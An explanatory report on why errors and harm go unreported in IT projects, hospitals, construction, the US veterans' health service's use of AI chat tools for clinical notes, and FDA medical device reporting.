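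Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, estimated how often managers slant their reports, using answers from 56 project managers and a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts. According to Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, the study suggests that managers slant 60% of their reports on high-risk projects, making twice as many too favorable as too gloomy. That means about 40% of reports are too favorable, 20% are too gloomy and 40% match what the manager thinks. The figures are rough because nobody checked the managers' answers against the actual state of their projects. They also cover only the slanting that managers know about.

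Sincere error adds to the underreporting caused by a lack of candor. Suppose managers recognize 70 out of 100 serious problems and play down 40% of those. Executives will then hear about 42. If every manager became completely candid, executives would hear about 70, but they still wouldn't hear about the 30 that managers failed to recognize.

Much of the related research also concerns deliberate silence. In laboratory experiments, researchers described a troubled project to participants and asked whether they would report the bad news. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied the harm that silence would cause. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, suggest that people are more willing to speak up if managers stress that little time remains to fix a defect before delivery. Because the researchers told participants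 that the project was in trouble, these experiments offer little evidence about people who fail to see the trouble. Promising to report an imaginary problem is also easier than reporting a real one.

Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people involved in nine technology projects in a US state government, where an oversight board reviewed every major project. They found misreporting in eight of the nine projects. Managers of one project reported unfinished work as complete and moved the rest into a "phase 2" and "phase 3" that the board's auditors did not review. Another team answered only the auditors' questions and offered no clarification, which it called "self-censoring". The board sponsored the research, which may have made some interviewees guarded, although the researchers promised them anonymity.

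Some of these managers knew they were leaving things out but did not think they were being dishonest. They considered the auditors' questions unfair and useless to the project, so they answered defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked for more, which made the managers even more defensive. Other poor reports had more innocent causes. On one project, team leaders passed on only what they considered relevant to their own teams. In the one project with no misreporting, the staff and auditors had taken time to agree on what the reports should contain.

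*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes a similar mixture in the planning of large projects. It attributes some underreporting of risk to sincere optimism and some to planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval over competing projects, and it considers both explanations necessary. However, a planner forecasting what might go wrong has more room for honest optimism than a manager has about an error that has already happened.

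### Why disclosure and good intentions may not be enough

A hospital could ask its digital office to declare its stake in the scribe whenever it reports on the scribe's safety. This would help readers treat the report with caution, but they would not know how large a correction to make. If the office reports 20 failures, readers cannot tell from the declaration whether the true number is 25 or 200. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* adds that people find it difficult to disregard bad advice once they have heard it.

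Disclosure might even make the reports worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally entitled to give biased advice, according to Decision Science News. Staff in the digital office might similarly feel that they had done their duty by declaring the office's interest, and leave the skepticism to their readers. Disclosure may therefore not be enough, but this doesn't justify keeping the stake secret, since readers who don't know about it have no reason to seek a second opinion.

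Appeals to integrity are also weak, because a person who already feels impartial can agree with a reminder to be impartial and change nothing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls it "moral seduction" when conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge. The agents who valued the fictional company were reminded to be impartial and rewarded for accuracy, and they were still biased. The experiments had no comparison group without the reminder, so it may have reduced the bias, but a large bias remained.

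Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman point out that legal penalties are usually distant and uncertain, while the pressure to please a client is immediate. Penalties can still deter people who knowingly slant their reports, and evidence from the technology projects suggests there are many such people.

### What close involvement adds

If a hospital takes the judgment away from the scribe's supporters, it often excludes the people who know the scribe best. The digital office may know that an update last Tuesday changed how the scribe handles drug names, or that the scribe confuses two speakers with similar voices. Someone without this knowledge could read the same notes and miss the pattern. Keil and colleagues acknowledge that judging the status of a technology project also takes considerable expertise, and the state's auditors never noticed that one team had moved its unfinished work into later phases.

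Research on lending describes a similar trade-off. Doering notes that personal relationships with borrowers should help lenders avoid or resolve problems, but may also keep them committed to bad loans. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* examined small banks in Texas from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated their commitment to bad loans more than those in larger ones. The paper interprets this as a cost of close lending relationships. But county size is only an indirect measure of closeness, and a bank in a small county may also have fewer other potential borrowers.

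Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. The more experienced of the 139 auditors gave much the same answers as the others. Bias also doesn't require much involvement. In the later experiments, the agents favored their side after a short exercise that taught them nothing the other side didn't know. Long involvement with a system may therefore help people notice its errors without helping them judge more fairly which ones matter.

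Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 errors. The digital office notices 80 but dismisses half of them as trivial or the doctor's fault, so it records 40. An outside reviewer notices only 50 but records them all. The reviewer's count is more accurate, even though the office noticed more errors. If the office passed on everything it noticed and the reviewer decided what counted as a failure, they would record 80. To reach that count, the office would have to send even the notes it considers harmless, such as one that turned "you could try aspirin" into "start aspirin".

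## Why hospital staff leave harm unreported

A hospital can fail to record an error like "start aspirin" even if nobody there cares whether the scribe succeeds. Hospitals miss a lot of harm from infections, surgery and ordinary drugs, where no one is promoting a new product. The best American figures come from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits the department's programs, including Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

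### Harm missing from hospital records

Reviewers for the inspector general read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events, including infections and severe bleeding caused by medication. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system, and got answers about 266.

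The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that hospitals captured 94 of the events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. The hospitals answered in 2023, about five years after the events, which may be why so many answers were unclear.

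The hospitals also explained why they had missed events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives these figures:

| Hospital's explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording it was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
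| The harm occurred after the patient went home | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare gives the third figure as 18%, which doesn't change the order of the reasons. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS Office of Inspector General's main report of July 2025, attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. Some hospitals required staff to record only events that led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

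The hospitals accepted that their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events, or about 10. By that standard they did well, recording 94 of roughly 104 events, or 90%.

The inspector general's definition is much broader. It includes harm that nobody could have prevented, according to a statement quoted by BenefitsPRO (2025). RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that the reviewers counted a rash from chemotherapy as harm, although such rashes are common even when care is faultless. This is a reasonable objection to calling every missed event a failure, since the physicians who reviewed the records judged only 43% of the harm preventable (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). But a hospital that never records known side effects will not notice if they become twice as common. The hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm than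 temporary harm, so they were not simply leaving out the minor cases.

### Whether hospitals have improved

The HHS Office of Inspector General's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), traced 293 events among patients who left hospital in October 2008 and found only 40 of them in the hospitals' incident reporting systems. Hospitals had missed 86% of the events, compared with 49% ten years later.

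The two figures measure different things. The 2012 study counted only incident reporting systems, including specialized ones such as infection logs. The later study also counted other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. In 2012, 18 of the 34 hospital administrators whom the inspector general interviewed already used record reviews, but events found only that way did not count as captured. The later study also classed 16% of events as "unclear." If hospitals had missed all of those, the later study's figure would be 65%, compared with 86% in 2012.

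The studies do not show that staff have become more willing to report harm. Hospitals may know about more of the harm than they used to, but software and record reviewers could account for all of the increase. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* says only that hospitals "may have improved".

In the 2012 study, administrators said they expected staff to report any harm to a patient, yet none of their hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. They thought staff had probably not recognized 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported that 25%, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%.

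Clear expectations seem to help staff report harm. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are often the focus of hospital safety efforts. But they reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infections. They also reported just 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. Some of these patients died of bleeding, a known risk of the blood thinners staff had given them. Lack of time alone probably doesn't explain these omissions, because busy staff would skip trivial events first.

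These explanations all come from the hospitals. An administrator answering a federal survey may not know that nurses are afraid of their manager, and has little reason to say so. The studies are therefore good evidence of how much harm went unreported, but weaker evidence of why staff didn't report it.

### Reports that hospitals owed to outsiders

Even when hospitals record harm internally, they may not report it to the outside bodies that require it. Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national system, and in 2018 about half of the states required reports of particular kinds of harm, usually the most serious. The inspector general found that 15 of the 94 captured events had to be reported under one or both of these requirements, but hospitals had reported five of them.

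| Required report | Events that qualified | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, to the national system | 9 | 4 |
| Serious harm, to the state | 8 | 1 |
| Either or both | 15 | 5 |

Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to their states had contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. The hospital could not confirm whether it had reported the case, and the inspector general counted "don't know" answers as not reported. Because the sample has only 15 events, the true national share could plausibly be from about 15% to 58%. The count also leaves out confidential reports to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that help hospitals learn from errors.

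Confusion probably explains some of the missing reports. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because it thought the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. A hospital also benefits from this kind of mistake, because an infection that the patient brought in doesn't count against it. Honest misunderstandings should sometimes lead hospitals to report infections they didn't have to. A study that counted both kinds of mistake could show whether the mistakes tend to favor the hospital. The inspector general's sample can't show this because it contains only five unreported infections.

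Falls in nursing homes are a useful contrast because it is hard to argue that a fall that puts someone in hospital wasn't harmful. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay among their Medicare residents, according to a September 2025 report listed in the inspector general's *Adverse Events* overview. Medicare publishes each home's rate of such falls to help families choose a home. This gives homes a motive not to report falls, although forgetfulness and poor paperwork would also leave falls unreported.

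### Better-led units with more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors than badly led ones. Her 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes, covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately sent a survey about the units to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

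Contrary to what she expected, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rankings matched exactly). Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain this. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place.

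Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made them feel "on trial." Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* also quotes a nurse under a punitive manager on being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old.

Comparing how investigators learned of the errors supports her conclusion. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also turned up in the charts. If the well-led units had made many more errors, more should have turned up in their charts too. Still, a study of eight units can't measure either correlation precisely, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from those investigators detected.

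Larger studies suggest that good leadership also prevents errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* covers 78 nursing units in 10 hospitals. Units that combined careful safety habits with trust in their manager reported fewer medication errors. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study in which Hannes Leroy and colleagues surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at their error reports six months later. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, while teams that felt safer speaking up reported more. A good manager may therefore reduce errors and increase the share that staff report, so the number of reports could rise or fall.

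These studies are about *safety culture*, the shared beliefs in a workplace about whether people can raise problems safely and whether anyone will act on them. The units Edmondson studied differed even within the same hospital, so a hospital-wide average can hide a ward where nobody speaks up. Reporting can also change without a measurable change in culture. In a small nursing project by MacKay, error reports rose on one unit after an intervention but not on a comparison unit. Staff answers to a standard culture survey stayed much the same.

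### When reporting seems pointless

Ethan Burris, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, distinguishes fear from futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but achieves nothing. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) interprets the inspector general's findings as evidence more of futility than of fear. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the inspector general heard from hospitals, not from the nurses who stayed silent.

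But nurses would have had reason to think reporting was pointless. The inspector general could tell what the hospital did next for 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after five. At that rate, a nurse who filed one report a year might wait eight years, on average, for a policy change, and might never hear about it.

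Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australian hospitals what discouraged them from reporting. Lack of feedback was the most common answer, chosen by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. Staff who never hear back can't tell whether their reports changed anything, though that isn't quite the same as believing that nothing will change. The reasons people give in a survey may also differ from what stops them on a busy shift.

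Staff who fear blame need a different remedy from staff who think reporting changes nothing. An anonymous form might reassure a nurse who fears blame, but the hospital would find it harder to tell that nurse what it had fixed.

### Missing injuries and safety bonuses

Workplace injuries allow a more direct test of safety culture, because US employers must log serious injuries and insurers keep a separate record. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the insurance program that covered their workers. The logs were missing 81% of the injuries they should have included at companies with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

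Suppose two contractors each have 100 injuries they should log. At these rates, the one with the good climate would log 53 and the other 19, so the contractor with the worse climate would look almost three times as safe. Clients often check injury rates before hiring a contractor, which gives all contractors a reason to keep the count low. Since both groups had this reason, it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it might help explain why even the better companies left out nearly half of their injuries.

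Some employers pay group bonuses for low injury counts. Unlike individual pay, these can discourage a worker from reporting an injury because the report would cost coworkers money. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will get $100 if nobody reports an injury this quarter. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. The worker may stay silent to avoid letting them down, even if the manager would have welcomed the report.

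There is little evidence on how often this happens. At the industrial facilities described earlier, the company rewarded low counts, but some employees also feared discipline. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) that about a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programs. It found six studies of their effects. Only two examined injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Experts nevertheless told the office that rewarding low injury rates might discourage workers from reporting injuries. A bonus can also lower the count by making people more careful, so researchers need an independent count of injuries to tell the two effects apart.

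### What an adoption campaign could add

Hospitals and contractors have reputations to protect, but most of the harm in these studies did not come from a product that anyone was promoting. The studies therefore provide a baseline for how much harm goes unreported without promotion, and an adoption campaign accounts only for underreporting beyond that baseline. Even a complete absence of reports, as at the US veterans' health service, is not enough to show that promotion was the cause.

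A campaign to promote an AI scribe could still make each of these ordinary causes worse. When a hospital introduces a scribe, it usually warns doctors that drafts contain mistakes and must be proofread. The warning is sensible, but it can lead doctors to expect errors such as an invented drug. They may then consider such an error a known complication that needs no report, which is how hospitals treated many of the harm events they missed.

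Hospitals often buy AI scribes to save doctors time. If managers fill that time with extra appointments, doctors will have more notes to check and no extra time to report errors. Doctors also sign the notes, so reporting an error they missed before signing means admitting to careless proofreading. If the department head has publicly praised the scribe, a doctor who keeps reporting its errors may also get a reputation for resisting new technology.

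A campaign can also make reports seem pointless. If the digital office answers every complaint by promising that the next version will be better, doctors may reasonably stop complaining until it arrives. And if a department wins a prize when 80% of its doctors use the scribe, a doctor whose report discourages colleagues from using it may lose the prize for everyone, as the worker with the sprained wrist did.

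Campaigns to promote an AI scribe could also increase reporting. They often put support staff on the wards in the first weeks, when doctors have the most questions, and those staff could write down the errors doctors mention. A hospital whose campaign taught doctors to report made-up drugs in the scribe's notes as routinely as nurses report falls might capture more errors than one that installed the software without a campaign.

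A hospital could find out which effect is larger by giving every department the same scribe and reporting form, but starting the campaign in some departments months before the others. Reviewers from outside the hospital would compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits to estimate how many errors each department had missed. The hospital would also need to track reports of something unrelated to the scribe, such as falls. If doctors and nurses in the campaign departments reported a smaller share of both, they might be busier. If they reported falls as reliably as before but a smaller share of the scribe's errors, the campaign would be the more likely cause.

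## Why the US veterans' health service had no reports of AI chat tool errors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest health system, with about 9 million enrolled veterans. Its staff can use two general-purpose AI chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in the transcript of a visit and ask for a draft note, so a chat tool can do much the same job as an AI scribe. The health service receives about 180,000 patient safety reports a year. During a review from October 2025 to February 2026, inspectors searched its reports for any mention of AI and found none.

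The inspectors work for VA's inspector general, a separate office from the one that audited Medicare hospitals. They described the search in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), published that June. In January they had warned, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026), that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

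### Two AI offices and a safety center

Two small offices led VA's work on AI in health care: the health service's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the Chief AI Officer's team in the department's technology office. They gave presentations and training on clinical uses of the chat tools, wrote tip sheets, and ran discussion sites where staff shared prompts (the instructions users type into a chat tool). Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts on one of these sites. The inspectors classed 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care, and 6 for other purposes.

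Nobody knew how often staff used the tools for patient care, because VA had no way to measure it. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using them. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that these outlets had added up the active users of two discussion sites, 10,997 and 4,835. Visiting a discussion site doesn't show that someone used a chat tool on a patient's record, and some people may have visited both sites and been counted twice.

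VA did have figures for the benefits. In its October 2025 AI strategy, it estimated that VA GPT saved each user about 10 hours a month, at a cost of $1.25, and made wider access to AI tools its first priority (VA, 2025). The National AI Institute also describes its goal as delivering safe and trustworthy AI, so the offices both promoted the tools and shared responsibility for their risks.

The health service's National Center for Patient Safety helps oversee its safety programs, but the AI offices did not coordinate with the center when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The center's AI lead told inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness." The center had met once about AI with the Digital Health Office, which includes the National AI Institute, and its other attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group.

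### How an error could leave no trace

Suppose a doctor pastes a transcript into VA GPT, and the note it writes changes "you could try aspirin" to "start aspirin". The doctor signs the note, and the patient takes the aspirin and bleeds. This might never be reported as an AI error, for several reasons.

VA's AI leaders likened the chat tools to search engines and emphasized the user's responsibility. On that view, a doctor who uses a chat tool's wrong answer has made the mistake, just like one who copies a wrong dose from a website, so there is no AI failure to report. VA OIG considered the analogy flawed because a chat tool writes new text instead of finding existing pages. A doctor can check who published a web page, but can check the aspirin line only by going back to the transcript.

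VA also decided which AI tools needed special safeguards. Federal policy requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, including those that serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health. VA put its own scribe, Ambient AI Scribe, in this category, so it had to test the tool before use, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance and collect feedback from users. VA also classed the public chatbot on its website as high-impact, according to Air Force Times. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared did a similar job to the scribe. The AI offices therefore did not have to test or monitor the chat tools' clinical notes. Doing so might have revealed errors that doctors had missed.

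If somebody did report the bleeding, the form had no AI category. The center's AI lead explained that a patient safety manager may choose a category that fits the patient's outcome and never identify an AI tool's role. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which runs military health care and shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. Around that time the agency was introducing its own AI note-writing tool, with a limited release from October to December 2025, according to its *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). There is no evidence that the release delayed its answer.

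The missing category cannot fully explain the result. The inspectors looked for any mention of AI, so they should also have found reports that blamed an AI tool but were filed under another category. But they did not publish their search terms, and a search for "AI" alone could have missed a report that mentioned only "Copilot".

Notes written with the chat tools carried no label either. An investigator who opened the bleeding patient's record would see an ordinary note signed by a doctor. The usual independent check was also impossible, because a reviewer who wanted to examine 500 AI-written notes could not identify them. Even with labels, the reviewer would need the transcripts that doctors had pasted into the tools.

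### What no reports can show

VA did not know how often its chat tools failed in patient care or what share of the failures staff reported. The inspector general cited outside research that found invented content in AI-written clinical notes at a rate of 1.5%. Of those errors, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were similarly serious. VA's tools and prompts may perform better or worse, but they probably made some mistakes.

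How many errors could have occurred without producing a single report depends on how likely staff were to report each one and mention AI:

| Chance that an error leads to a report mentioning AI | Number of errors that would still leave a 5% chance of no such reports |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

The first row uses the share of harm that American hospitals' incident systems captured in 2008. If VA staff had reported AI errors at that rate, the absence of reports would suggest that few harmful errors had occurred. But the 2008 figure counts any report of the harm, and a VA employee also had to recognize that an AI tool was involved and write that down. The chance that a harmful error was reported this way may have been well under 1%, in which case there could have been hundreds of errors or almost none.

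### The offices' reasons

VA leaders told inspectors that they had prioritized rapid access to the chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

This closely follows federal policy. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI. He also told them to let trained and accountable officials accept AI risks at "the lowest appropriate level".

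There is a reasonable case for what the offices did. Staff can use a chat tool for almost anything, so nobody could test every use in advance. The policy also requires its minimum safeguards only for high-impact AI. To count as high-impact, AI must serve as a *principal* basis for a decision, and a doctor has often decided on the treatment before anyone drafts the note. After the January warning, a VA spokesperson told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. The inspectors themselves had used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, and they did not consider that use high-impact.

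But the high-impact category applies to particular uses of AI, so VA could have required safeguards for clinical notes without requiring them for meeting agendas. Vought also states that a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. If a doctor's review were enough to exempt a tool, VA would not have needed to class its scribe as high-impact. A doctor with ten minutes to finish a note is also in a different position from an official who accepts a risk on behalf of a hospital. The same policy encouraged VA to move quickly, but it also requires agencies to manage risks in proportion to their seriousness, and it did not instruct VA to leave the clinical use of chat tools unmonitored.

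The policy also requires each agency's Chief AI Officer both to promote the adoption of AI and to set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", who should promote lower-risk AI and reduce the risks of higher-impact AI. An officer who classes a popular tool as high-impact takes on extra work and may slow its adoption. The civil liberties group ACLU (2025) published an April 2025 email in which Charles Worthington, then VA's technology and AI chief, summarized the new policy for colleagues. He listed both categorizing uses of AI and encouraging adoption among the officer's duties, and he thought the policy largely directed VA to keep doing what it was doing. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the Biden administration created the position,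 so the dual role may be older than the 2025 push to remove barriers.

### How much promotion explains

VA OIG concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced their decisions about oversight. It did not find that anyone had suppressed a report or discouraged staff from filing one. However, the inspectors interviewed leaders, not the doctors and nurses who used the tools, so they probably would not have learned if staff on a particular ward were pressured not to report errors.

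A lack of resources may also be part of the explanation. Three people at the National AI Institute could hardly have checked every prompt that staff shared. VA had also reported difficulty in complying with federal AI policy and in finding enough technical resources and money, according to GAO's *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025), testimony from Congress's audit agency. But inviting the safety center to meetings takes little time, and by June, after the inspector general's January warning, the center had a seat on the health service's AI assessment subcommittee. Such a warning can make any office rearrange its priorities, but the change shows that the earlier lack of coordination was not simply due to understaffing.

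VA's AI leaders accepted safeguards for its scribe, which had an obvious clinical purpose. This suggests that they were not trying to avoid oversight altogether. They may have sincerely seen the chat tools as office software, but that view would also have suited their interest in rapid access, and the evidence doesn't show which reason led them to it.

The safety center, which had no stake in adoption, asked for an AI category in 2025. The AI offices, which did have a stake, introduced the tools without involving the center. We would expect this difference from a conflict of interest, but looking for safety problems is also the center's job, so it might have asked first even if the AI offices had no interest in how many people used the tools.

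Hospitals elsewhere also produce few reports about AI. Pennsylvania's patient safety agency found very few that described AI as a cause, even though VA's policy doesn't cover the state's hospitals. VA might have had almost no reports even if it had been indifferent to chat tools, because its staff would still have struggled to notice the errors and trace them to AI. Promotion explains why VA lacked safeguards better than it explains why VA lacked reports. It contributed to the lack of reports mainly because testing and monitoring could have found errors that busy doctors missed.

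### Corrections due in April 2027

The health service agreed to integrate AI risks into its existing safety programs and to consider whether the chat tools need the same safeguards as the scribe. It agreed only "in principle" to define which clinical uses are permissible. The target date for all three is April 2027. The safety center is leading the work on the reporting system, which includes adding an AI category in a coming update. The center also plans to teach staff to recognize and report AI errors, and it wants investigations of serious incidents to consider whether AI contributed.

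A new category for AI reports should make them easier to find, but it will not help a doctor notice an instruction that the AI made up. None of the three recommendations is specifically to label AI-written notes, though the health service has promised "transparency mechanisms", which might include labels.

The National AI Institute and the Chief AI Office co-chair the group writing the new guidance on clinical use. They know the tools well and will work with other parts of the health service, including the subcommittee where the safety center now has a seat. But they also support the tools, and they will still lead decisions about how to test and monitor them. An independent safety office would have no adoption goal to protect. The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. A doctor who worries about a penalty may leave VA GPT out of an incident report, and the new category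 would then miss that incident.

Little public sign of progress has appeared since June 2026. In November, Bureaucracy Times still gave April 2027 as the date for the corrections and reported that officials connected with the plan had left. Worthington had announced his departure in March, and John Bartrum, the health chief who signed the response, resigned in July. John Figueroa became acting head, according to FedScoop.

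VA is meanwhile expanding its use of AI for notes. It tested the scribe at about 10 medical centers in late 2025 and has spent 2026 extending it toward every facility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department was seeking a contract covering the whole organization. If the AI category becomes available during this expansion, reports will probably rise because staff are using more AI and because they will have a category to report under. To know whether the tools are also making more mistakes, VA will need to count how many notes they write and check a sample against transcripts.

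## What happens when medical device makers report on their own products

VA's reporting form had no category for AI errors, so it is hard to tell how much the AI offices' interest in the tools affected reporting. Medical device makers, by contrast, have had detailed reporting rules since the 1990s. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, when one of their products may have killed or seriously injured someone, and they can face fines or prosecution if they don't. They also profit from the products they report on. If they still report late or incompletely, the lack of a suitable form can't be the reason.

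### From a faulty device to a public report

An *adverse event report* is a notice to a regulator that a medical product malfunctioned or may have caused a death or injury. The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Device makers submit the vast majority of them, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

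Suppose an infusion pump starts delivering a drug into a patient's vein too fast, and a nurse stops it before it does any harm. The hospital must report serious injuries to the maker, and deaths to both the maker and FDA, but reporting a malfunction like this one is voluntary. Importers must report malfunctions, but only to the maker, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. So the maker is often the only one required to tell FDA about a near miss.

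The nurse might mention the pump to a visiting sales representative. Under FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a maker generally counts as aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is, including those in sales. It then has 30 calendar days to report the event, or five working days if it has to act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health".

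The maker has to decide whether the pump malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If it did, the maker must report the malfunction when a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in such harm. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The maker can't argue that the fault was a one-off, because FDA presumes that every malfunction will recur. The guidance lists five situations in which a malfunction is reportable:

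- The chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is more than remote.
- The malfunction affects the device in a catastrophic way that may lead to death or serious injury.
- The device can no longer do its essential job, which could lead to serious harm.
- The device is a long-term implant or keeps the patient alive. (FDA adds that a fault in an implant is reportable only if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm.)
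- The maker recalls or corrects the device because of the malfunction, or would have to.

These rules leave a lot to the maker's judgment. The maker does not have to report an event if it has information from which a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to serious harm and would not be likely to. Doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers qualify, and the guidance does not require them to be independent of the company. Even if a hospital has already filled in the official form, under the guidance the maker submits it to FDA once the maker agrees that the event is reportable. The maker must record its reasons for not reporting, so that an FDA inspector can check them later.

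Blaming the user can also keep a near miss out of the database. A maker must report a death or serious injury even if the user's mistake contributed to it. But if nobody was seriously hurt and the maker decides that a nurse simply set a pump wrong, it does not have to report the incident. FDA warns that such mistakes often reflect problems with a device's labels, controls or design. For example, a nurse may type 50 instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see.

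Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the maker must report every later case of it, even harmless ones. The maker can stop after two years without another death or serious injury from the same fault, or sooner if FDA accepts evidence that the risk is remote. The maker also investigates whether the fault caused any later death, so if it wrongly blames the patient's illness, it may stop reporting the fault. FDA recommends that companies send the agency their data and reasons when they stop reporting.

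### Reports that arrive late

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often makers met the 30-day deadline for reporting adverse events to FDA. They compared the date a maker said it learned of an event with the date FDA received the report, for 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, makers submitted 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

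Nearly 30% of makers' reports were late or impossible to check. TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* describes nearly a third as late, but only 600,497 reports, or 13.5%, were demonstrably late. Some of the undated reports may have been on time, but a maker that omits the date prevents anyone from checking.

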